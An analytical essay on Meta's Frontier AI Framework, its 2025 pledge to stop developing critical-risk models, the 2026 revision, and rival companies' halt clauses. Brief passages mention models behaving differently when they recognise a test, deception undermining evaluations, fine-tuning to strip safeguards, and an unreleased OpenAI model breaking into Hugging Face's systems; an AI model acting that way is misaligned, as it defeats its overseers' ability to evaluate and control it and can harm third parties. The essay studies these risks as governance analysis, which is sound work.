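# Meta's Frontier AI Framework and its pledge to halt critical-risk development

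## What Meta published in February 2025 and why

The Frontier AI Framework, first published on 3 February 2025, set out how Meta would handle catastrophic risks from its most advanced AI systems (Meta, 2025). Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama family of AI models. The framework sorted future models into three risk tiers (moderate, high and critical). Meta promised not to release a high-risk model outside the company until it had lowered the risk. It also promised to stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not lower the risk through measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who may use it.

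Neither promise is current policy. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the 2025 framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical-risk models, and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.

### The promise made in Seoul

Meta wrote the 2025 framework because it had promised governments one. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Meta, had agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

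Two of the eight numbered paragraphs matter most for Meta's later framework. Under Paragraph II, companies should set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They should explain how they chose those thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Under Paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may develop and deploy it further only if the residual risk, the risk left over after mitigations, would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Meta's pledge to halt critical-risk development is its version of this commitment.

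The commitments let companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly, and they carry no penalties. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used his statement in the same release to promote Llama 3 and the company's open-source safety tools and to argue for wide access to the technology. He did not mention thresholds or halting.

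The frameworks that the signatories had promised were still a new kind of document. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, dates the first examples to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. Meta published its own a week before the deadline, the Paris AI Action Summit, which took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025.

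Meta announced the framework in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) and cited the Seoul commitment as the reason for publishing it. But the company made the case for open source before it described any risk procedure, and called open-sourcing AI "essential for cementing America's position as a leader in technological innovation". The framework's stated aim was to get the most benefit from advanced AI while guarding against the gravest risks, and Meta wrote in it that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The framework was therefore a set of exceptions to a policy of open release, and understanding them requires knowing what an open release involves.

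### Open weights

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until the model performs well. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta and others often call such models "open source". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower term "open-weight" because most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

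A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, because other people then have copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, as Tse and colleagues explain, the developer no longer sees how people use the model. Users can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) to remove the safeguards and then share the altered copy. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken the safeguards by accident. Later fixes reach only the users who choose to install them.

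Open release does have real benefits. Outside researchers can inspect an open-weight model directly, hospitals or firms can run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and developers can adapt it to languages that commercial providers neglect. Meta also made a safety argument, that independent testing by the wider community would reveal risks the company had missed. This is a sound reason to open a model of moderate capability but a weak one for a model near the top of the risk scale, because Meta can no longer take the model back by the time outsiders discover the danger.

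An open-weight developer therefore relies almost entirely on the judgement it makes before release. Meta distinguished between closed deployment in its own products, limited release to trusted partners and full release of the weights, and it planned each model's tests around the intended route. The distinction matters because several of the mitigations Meta listed depend on control over access. Misuse filters and blocks on users in certain countries work for a hosted service but do little once someone has the weights.

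### The outcomes-led method

Meta called its approach to setting danger thresholds "outcomes-led". It started with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the abilities a model would need to help cause them. Meta thought that capabilities alone, such as the ability to write working attack software, were a poor guide because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. It also argued that outcomes stay fairly stable while capabilities keep changing, and that its approach would keep it from slowing useful models over purely theoretical risks.

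The first step was to choose the catastrophic outcomes. Meta included an outcome only if it met all four of these criteria:

- Plausible: experts can trace a causal path to the outcome and write at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring the outcome about, at that scale, cost or level of skill, with existing tools and resources.
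- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage arrives at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The third criterion focuses on the danger that AI adds, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that standards of this type can allow "risk creep", in which each model in a series may add too little danger to count as new even though together they add a good deal. The fourth criterion leaves out harms that build up slowly, which Meta said in 2026 that it dealt with through other processes.

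Meta then developed threat scenarios, which describe how some actor could use a model to bring about a catastrophic outcome. It did this in exercises with its own specialists and, where it saw a need, outside experts. It considered both states and private groups, and both skilled and unskilled attackers. A scenario only had to cover an essential part of the route to the outcome. Meta reasoned that if a model could not make that part possible, it could not be used to produce the catastrophe. This holds only if every route to the outcome passes through the scenario. The test would miss an attacker who found another route, which is presumably one reason Meta planned to repeat the exercises periodically.

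Meta derived a list of enabling capabilities from each scenario. These are the abilities a model must have before the scenario can work. For the automated break-in of a well-defended corporate network, the list includes solving complex "capture the flag" problems (staged hacking exercises) as reliably as a professional.

Before training, Meta staff picked a "reference class" of similar models, from Meta and other developers, to estimate what the new model would be able to do. They then ran an "absence validation test" on an early version to check whether it lacked the enabling capabilities. If it did, they continued training and monitoring it; otherwise, they studied it more closely. This could include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with access to the model against a control group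 that has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta also said it would equip the test version with the kind of software tools a real attacker might add, and would typically test again near the end of training.

After that, staff applied mitigations, assessed the residual risk and passed the case to senior managers for a decision on release.

### Six outcomes, all of them misuse

Meta's list had three cybersecurity entries. The first was the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. The second was the automated discovery and exploitation of serious, previously unknown flaws in popular software before defenders could repair them, where the flaws would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. The third was widespread economic damage from fraud, in which AI runs long confidence schemes from first contact to moving the money.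 The fraud scenario required the scheme to cost much less than the same services on the black market. The other two scenarios required that low cost, a short time, or both.

The other three concerned chemical and biological weapons, and Meta arranged them by the skill of the attacker and the novelty of the weapon:

- known weapons of medium impact in the hands of people with low or moderate skill;
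- high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, in the hands of highly skilled groups;
- new high-impact biological weapons with capabilities that no existing agent has, developed by highly skilled groups.

Meta stressed that none of the six outcomes described what its models could do at the time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, said that the bar for the cyber outcomes looked very high. The wording supports this, since a model that helped a human team break into a well-defended company, but could not run the operation from start to finish, would fall short of the first outcome.

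Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, was not a risk domain in the 2025 framework, though Meta added it in 2026. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, credited the company with keeping its Seoul promise but objected that it had dealt only with misuse when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend. Meta did mention that deception by a model could make test results unreliable, and that automated AI research could make a model more capable after testing. In both cases the concern was the accuracy of a misuse test, and neither behaviour could by itself place a model in a higher tier.

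### Three tiers and the people who assigned them

Meta used the tests to assign a model to one of three risk tiers, moderate, high or critical. The choice between moderate and high depended on uplift, the improvement a model gives someone over the tools they already have. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

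| Tier | Test | Security measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Release, with mitigations that suit the test results and the type of release |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a full threat scenario | Only a core research team has access; protections against hacking and theft | Do not release; apply mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate |
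| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | Only a small number of experts have access; protections against hacking and theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Stop development |

Meta said it would weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release a model below the critical tier. It conceded that measuring benefits is as imprecise as measuring risks and that some subjectivity would remain.

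The 2025 framework named no responsible officer. Research and product teams reviewed the residual-risk assessment, joined by reviewers from other disciplines as needed. "A leadership team" then asked for more testing, required further mitigations or approved the release. Senior decision-makers also made the final decision on whether a model's uplift was significant. Meta let third parties contribute where it thought appropriate but gave them no power to overrule the company.

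Meta also did not attach numbers to the tiers. It said the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", and that no fixed set of scores could show when a model had enough of the enabling capabilities. It declined to commit to a fixed set of tests for the same reason. This position was common in the industry, and defensible. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, AI developers lack the decades of component-failure data that nuclear engineers can use to estimate risk, and rely largely on expert judgement.

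The framework fits awkwardly with the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Meta's own staff could make that assessment, but outsiders would have struggled to check it because Meta had published no measure of "significant" and withheld the full details of its threat scenarios while it considered how to balance transparency with security.

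## When the 2025 framework required development to stop

The halt pledge is a single sentence. If Meta assessed a frontier AI model as critical and could not mitigate the risk, Meta wrote, "we will stop development". Under the framework's definitions and its table of risk tiers, the pledge applied only when four conditions were met. The model had to count as frontier AI. It had to "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios. Meta had to be unable to mitigate the risk, and it had to reach that conclusion for "the proposed deployment context", the way it planned to release or use the model. Meta's own staff judged whether each condition was met.

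### Which models counted

Meta defined the scope of the 2025 framework in two different ways. Section 1.1 covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The appendix covers only models that exceed those capabilities, and only if they are general-purpose generative models that Meta is developing for release or deployment. The difference matters most for a company behind its rivals. Under the appendix, a Meta model that only matched the best existing system would fall outside the framework, however dangerous it was, so the halt pledge would not apply to it.

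In practice Meta applied the framework more broadly than the narrow definition required. In 2025 it assessed Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, for the framework's cyber, chemical and biological risks and rated it moderate. According to *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced it, the model beat open-weight models of similar size and competed with some larger ones. That is well short of exceeding the frontier, so the narrow definition would not have required the assessment.

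### The meaning of "uniquely enable"

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome", without which the threat scenario would not occur.

One condition is that the model has to make the whole scenario possible. The Center for AI Policy objected that a model could help with one important step of an attack and still miss the threshold. This is correct for the critical tier but too harsh on the framework as a whole, because such a model could still be high-risk, in which case Meta could continue developing it but not release it.

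The other hurdle is counterfactual, because it depends on what would happen if the model did not exist. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model still counts as unique if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing, which Meta did not specify. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) read the definition as a test of marginal risk, the difference in risk between having the model and some baseline without it. They too found it unclear how Meta would apply the test.

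Meta also reserved the right to remove catastrophic outcomes from its list if they no longer met its criteria. Once a competitor's model made an outcome achievable, Meta could argue that the outcome was no longer "net new", remove it, and avoid having to stop development over it.

The line between the high and critical tiers is also unclear because the cyber scenarios include a price. Skilled criminals can already do some of this work for a fee, and the scenarios describe doing it for much less. A model that only cuts the cost could be said to enable such a scenario, since nobody could carry it out at that price before, or merely to give uplift towards something already possible. Meta may have to halt development under the first reading but only has to withhold the model under the second. The framework has no rule for choosing between them.

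### Mitigation and the deployment plan

The 2025 framework defines critical risk in two ways. Section 3.3 rates a model critical if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and requires development to stop if that risk also "cannot be mitigated". The tier table includes "cannot be mitigated" in the definition of critical itself. Both versions require a stop in the same cases, but they classify a dangerous model with effective safeguards differently. Section 3.3 rates it critical and limits access to a small number of experts. In the table, it fits neither the critical tier nor the high tier, because a high-risk model does not enable any full scenario. Presumably Meta would have rated the model again with its safeguards in place, but the table does not include this step.

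Only the table mentions the proposed deployment context. Including it makes the halt depend on a plan that Meta writes and can change. Meta also said it might consider how much money an attacker would need, and obstacles such as access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. These factors are reasonable, since a model's danger depends on who can use it and what else they need. For open weights, though, the context has to include everything that users may later do to the model, which is hard to test.

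Meta's tests to inform the release of Code World Model were milder than the conditions the model could face once released. Meta intended to publish the weights, so anyone would be able to retrain the model. But in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and it did not test malicious fine-tuning. It also gave the model only two basic tools for the hacking exercises. Meta disclosed both limits and said it intended to explore malicious fine-tuning in future.

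### From pause to stop

The table sets out what Meta would do once a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario. It would pause development and work through four steps:

1. Apply mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate, as far as possible.
2. Carry out a new threat-modelling exercise to find out whether any other barrier stands between the model and the catastrophic outcome.
3. If there is such a barrier, add new threat scenarios to the framework, repeat the assessments and assign the model to the appropriate tier.
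4. If there is none, keep investigating mitigations and do not develop the model further until adequate ones have been found.

The framework uses "pause" and "stop" for two different stages. The pause begins when a model appears dangerous, before Meta has determined whether the catastrophe is achievable. It becomes a stop if Meta finds neither a remaining barrier nor an adequate mitigation. The stop ends when Meta has "identified" adequate mitigations, and the framework does not require staff to install or test them first. Meta did not name anyone who would decide when to resume, and it did not commit to telling the public that a pause had begun.

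Meta's definition of "development" is also a problem. It covers training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release, so a literal stop would forbid the work that the four steps call for. Fine-tuning is the first mitigation on Meta's list, and the model's tier cannot change without new evaluations. Meta must have meant that it would stop making the model more capable while safety work continued. But it did not say so, and the boundary is not obvious, because developers use the same techniques to make a model safer and to make it more useful.

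The most unusual step lets Meta respond to a critical finding by amending the framework. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since success in one scenario does not prove that the whole catastrophe is possible. But a barrier that prevents the catastrophe today may be gone next year, when published weights would still be in circulation. The high tier gives some protection against this, because the amendment permits further development but not release.

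### One model in four situations

A hypothetical Meta model can find and exploit serious flaws in popular software without human help. It cheaply finds flaws that would take an expert team a month or more to find, which matches one of Meta's cyber scenarios. No other system can do this. Meta plans to publish the weights, and users could remove every safeguard it has tried. The framework requires Meta to pause development when tests reveal the ability, and to stop development if it finds no further barrier. Changing any one of these facts would change the outcome.

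If a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, development need not stop, because the attacks could happen without Meta's model. Meta might rate its model moderate and release it, since it would add little to what attackers already have. The answer is less certain if the rival keeps its model behind strong filters, because attackers could not use that model freely and Meta's weights would be the first version available to them. The better reading is that development must stop in this case, but Meta never specified whether a rival's model has to be available to attackers or merely exist.

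Now suppose there is no rival, but Meta replaces its open-weights plan with a restricted service for vetted customers. Development may continue if access controls and filters would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because Meta can now mitigate the risk in the context it proposes. If testers keep getting past the filters, development must stop. If Meta later returned to the open-weights plan, it would need a new assessment.

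The result is different if Meta finds a further barrier to the catastrophic outcome. The scenario covers finding and exploiting the flaws, but that outcome also requires doing so before defenders can find and patch them. If Meta's exercise showed that defenders would patch the flaws in time, Meta could write this obstacle into a new scenario and move the model to the high tier. Meta must pause development during the investigation but may then resume it. It may not release the model externally until it has reduced the risk to moderate.

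Finally, Meta might keep the model for internal use. The framework would still apply, since its definition of closed deployment includes internal deployment. But development would usually not have to stop, because limiting access to trusted staff is a way to mitigate misuse by outsiders. It would have to stop if Meta could not protect the weights from theft or misuse by employees and had no other adequate mitigation. A pure research model that Meta never meant to deploy might not be covered, because the appendix applies only to models that Meta is developing "for release or deployment".

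### The critics and Meta's reasons

In his February 2025 post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought Meta could easily avoid ever triggering the stop. Meta could narrow the proposed deployment context, or point out that very aggressive mitigations would make the model safe, even if they also made it much less useful. He read the framework as mostly a promise to keep a dangerous model's weights private and to give any hosted version decent protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

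Meta's stated aim of judging actual harm, rather than capability alone, is a partial answer to him. The same weights are far less dangerous on a guarded server than on a public download page, so a company that restricts its model after a bad test result has reduced the danger. This justifies considering the deployment plan, but not leaving it entirely to Meta, which could have set a minimum, for instance by assuming in every assessment that someone might steal the weights. Stein-Perlman's reading fits the four variants above well, since in them the pledge constrains release much more than development.

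Meta has a better answer to his complaint about the high cyber thresholds. Halting development is the most drastic measure in the framework, so a high threshold is reasonable as long as the high-risk tier catches lesser dangers. He is right, though, that the mitigations look unpromising where Meta gave any detail. Its examples are fine-tuning, misuse filters and response protocols, screening and blocking by country, and staged release. Meta set no standard for how well any of them must work.

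Meta weighed a model's expected benefits against its risks, but no benefit could excuse a critical-risk model. Meta also said that considering benefits led it towards mitigations that would not eliminate them, which could still favour lighter safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggested that if Meta releases a model with weaker mitigations because of its benefits, other companies that measure their risk against Meta's models may weaken their own mitigations.

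Collman, Rogero and Brewer raised a broader objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They credited Meta with setting out explicit conditions for a halt, but objected that the conditions covered only dangers that Meta had already identified and could simulate, and only harm from deploying a model, not from training it. They argued that failing to find a causal path to a disaster does not show that no path exists. They also noted that Meta had no process for estimating the probability that its tests had missed something.

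Meta said that requiring a scenario it could simulate made the framework "implementable" and allowed decisions based on evidence. This is partly right, because staff cannot apply a halt rule without a trigger they can test. But such a rule gives no protection against a danger nobody thought of. Meta could have kept its testable triggers and added a wider safety margin or a limit on how far capabilities may grow between tests. Its pledge that it "will" stop was still firmer than much of what other companies had written. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development.

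### Should a rival's model count?

The best argument for a counterfactual test is that a halt should prevent something. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, stopping work on Meta's version deprives people of its benefits and leaves attackers just as capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. They also consider it easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

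If the baseline includes competitors' models, two companies could each build a model that can carry out the software attacks described above, and neither would have to stop. The attacks could occur with the other company's model, so neither model would be unique. Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in liability law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Meta's definition is the same kind of "but-for" test, which courts in some jurisdictions would set aside to hold all the mine owners liable.

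A second dangerous model may increase the risk even when one is already available. It would leave the risk unchanged only if attackers knew about the first model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. A company would also have to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from incomplete public information, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer.

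The baseline can rise over several releases, which can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging open-weight releases in particular against current and previous ones as a slippery slope.

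Meta made this kind of comparison when it assessed Code World Model. It measured the model against three open models, including its own Llama 4 Maverick, and concluded that release was unlikely to raise the risk meaningfully "beyond the current ecosystem baseline". The absolute results were also reassuring. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, took over none of ten test machines and completed one of 12 exploitation tasks that Meta had designed itself. Meta could have based the moderate rating on these scores alone. Instead it based the rating on the comparison, a method that would also pass a much more dangerous model if equally dangerous ones were already public.

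A fixed baseline would avoid this while keeping the counterfactual question. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI (such as one with only 2023-level technology), from a post-AI baseline, which is the riskiest models already available. The pre-AI baseline is better for a halt pledge, despite the competitive disadvantage, because a pledge is needed most when several companies are approaching the same danger at once. Meta moved partway toward this baseline in 2026, when it redefined a "net new" outcome as one that nobody could bring about without general-purpose AI.

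## What the April 2026 revision changed, and how other companies' rules compare

Meta published the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. In a change log at the end of the framework, Meta explained that the new labels, "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", mean it may now proceed at every tier once it has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

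The high tier changed less than its new label suggests, because the 2025 framework already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate.

### New tests, wider scope and two named officers

Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main test. A model now meets the test if it is "a material factor" in the outcome, even if the outcome could have happened without it. In 2025 only the critical tier depended on "uniquely enable", although Meta describes the replacement in its change log as a change to both upper tiers. The high tier depended on significant uplift, and it is not obvious whether that test or the new one is easier to meet.

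The April 2026 revision widened the framework's scope. It now extends to models that are likely to be more capable than Meta's own earlier models in one of the risk areas, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous. It also covers any general-purpose model that Meta develops for deployment and trains with at least 10^26 computing operations. Trailing its rivals therefore no longer exempts Meta from its own rules.

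Meta chose to test for two failures in its new risk domain, loss of control. One is losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, for instance because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The other is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. The framework lists nuclear and radiological risks and AI control of physical machinery only as emerging areas, which cannot yet put a model in a higher tier.

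The 2025 framework left decisions to an unnamed leadership team. Under the 2026 revision, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's tier, using tests of the model without its safeguards. One passage allows either officer to approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director, so the two are not independent checks on each other. No outside body has a veto.

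| Tier in 2026 | Test | Security | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model | Deploy |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Tighter access to the weights; protection against theft and tampering | Deploy only after validated mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
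| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | Tighter access under the two officers' oversight, as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy on the same condition as the high tier |

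The new table drops the rules that only a core research team could access high-risk models and only a small number of experts could access critical-risk ones.

### Two routes to the critical tier

A model can now be rated critical because of what might happen while Meta is still developing it. Meta's examples include training the model and building "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. For chemical and biological risks, Meta also mentions theft of the weights, internal use and the model acting on its own. This change partly answers the MIRI essay's complaint that the 2025 framework considered only harm from deployment. The new criterion also has no uniqueness requirement, so Meta's model stays in the critical tier even if a rival's model is equally dangerous.

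The deployment route is the 2025 test with little change, and the uncertainties about "uniquely enable" and the proposed deployment remain. Meta added that the route covers new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company cannot "adequately characterize or bound". This precaution is sensible, but it fits poorly with a test in which Meta must first decide whether the model is indispensable to a known scenario.

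### What is left of the halt

Meta's April 2026 revision removed the halt pledge from the sentence that had contained it. The research organisation METR quotes the old wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The 2026 sentence is almost identical but omits the words "stop development and".

Under Table 1, Meta may continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which the table does not define. Section 3.3 of the framework is stricter. If a model becomes critical by either route, Meta will continue developing it only after it has completed its risk assessments and put in place validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change log uses the same standard as Section 3.3, so the stricter reading is the better one.

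On that reading, much of the halt survives. Meta acknowledges in section 3.3 that the security a critical model needs, including severe limits on who can access its weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". The new condition is tougher in one respect, because Meta must now implement and validate its mitigations, not merely identify them, before work continues. The revision drops the old four-step pause procedure, but the requirement to complete the risk assessments first should have much the same effect.

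The label "Develop with Mitigations" is still strange for the deployment route, because that route applies only where Meta has no adequate mitigation. Meta cannot develop such a model with mitigations until it finds adequate ones or changes its deployment plan.

Under the new text, Meta would now rate the hypothetical model that cheaply finds serious flaws in popular software at least high risk, even if a rival had already published an equally capable model, because the scenario now compares cost and time with what is feasible without frontier AI. Meta could not publish the weights unless its safeguards held up against users who retrain the model. The model would be critical risk if thieves could take it during training and use it for attacks, or if no rival had anything similar and Meta insisted on open weights. Switching to a service for vetted customers could remove the second reason for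 a critical rating, as in 2025, but not the first.

### Stricter or weaker?

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version of the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and pointed to its wider range of risks, stronger deployment decisions and new public reports on Meta's models. It did not mention that "Stop" had been removed. Meta promises in the framework to justify each change in the change log, but the log lists the changes without giving reasons.

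There is a good case for Meta's view. A model no longer has to be indispensable to a catastrophe before Meta must act, and harm during development now counts. Meta must also now publish a preparedness report with each frontier model release, closed or open, covering the test results, the mitigations and the reasons for deployment, and update it after a major incident. It promised a written specification of how each model should behave, and it is developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework without retaliation.

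The change drew little outside reaction. On the day Muse Spark launched, Fortune (2026) reported that the model had been evaluated for safety under the updated framework. The clearest criticism came three months later from the reviewers of the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. The institute listed Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

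Both readings are partly right, because the revision restricts more models but makes the most severe restriction harder for outsiders to check. In 2025, evidence that Meta was still making an unmitigated critical model more capable would have shown that it had broken its promise. Now a critic would also have to show that Meta's judgement of "acceptable" risk was wrong. The preparedness reports help outsiders only after a model is released. For internal use, Meta promises to send the authorities summaries of its risk assessments "as appropriate", and the public may never learn of a critical model that Meta doesn't release.

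### California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, in the wording METR quotes. As enacted, it also requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, and it allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

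The act requires a company to follow its own framework but does not require that framework to include a promise to halt. A developer can therefore replace a strict promise with a looser one and still comply. Vague wording is also harder to enforce, since a prosecutor would find "stop development" much easier to apply than "within acceptable levels". This gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, although Meta did not cite the act when it dropped the word.

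A company can also put its legal duties and its other promises in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its obligations in California and the EU. Its older *Preparedness Framework* continued to cover practices that go beyond the law, with its own definitions of catastrophic risk. Whether California can enforce a pledge may therefore depend on which document contains it.

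In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may proceed with development only if they find the risks acceptable. Meta remained subject to the AI Act but did not take on these commitments.

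### Halt clauses at other companies

Meta's 2025 pledge was not unusual. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 company policies it compared in December 2025. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each loosened their conditions, and all three now make some allowance for what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, regardless of deployment plans. It also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

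Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions committed it to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but the new one commits it to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse this "walk-back".

Google DeepMind changed its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2025. The first version, from 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if mitigations were not ready in time. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the 2025 text, under which a model reaching an alert threshold leads to a "response plan" that internal councils review and approve. METR still counted the policy among those with a halt condition, while the Future of Life Institute's report called for an end to "backsliding".

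| Company and version | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Either route to the critical tier | Continue development only after validated safeguards bring the risk to moderate or lower | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | No explicit clause, but a rival's model can defeat the "uniquely enable" test |
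| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model in development reaches a Critical capability threshold | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; halt until OpenAI has specified them | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | May adjust requirements after a rival's unsafe release |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Significant catastrophic risk while Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay development | Company leadership; the 2025 version sent high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The commitment lapses without a significant lead |
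| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A model reaches an alert threshold for a critical capability | Draw up and approve a response plan | Internal safety and compliance councils | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

Meta's clause is the firmest of the four on paper, since it alone names a risk level that a critical model must be brought down to and has no explicit exception for what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's report found that the companies' recent statements also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all expressed support for the option to pause, but only if several companies and countries stop together on verifiable terms.

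OpenAI's clause is the only one of these that has been tested publicly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which closely resembles the software-flaw example. One outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the threshold "extremely high" when OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025.

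The evidence about Astra came shortly after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments in describing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold and many Astra workloads paused until staff could move those workloads to more secure systems. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra with added protections on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

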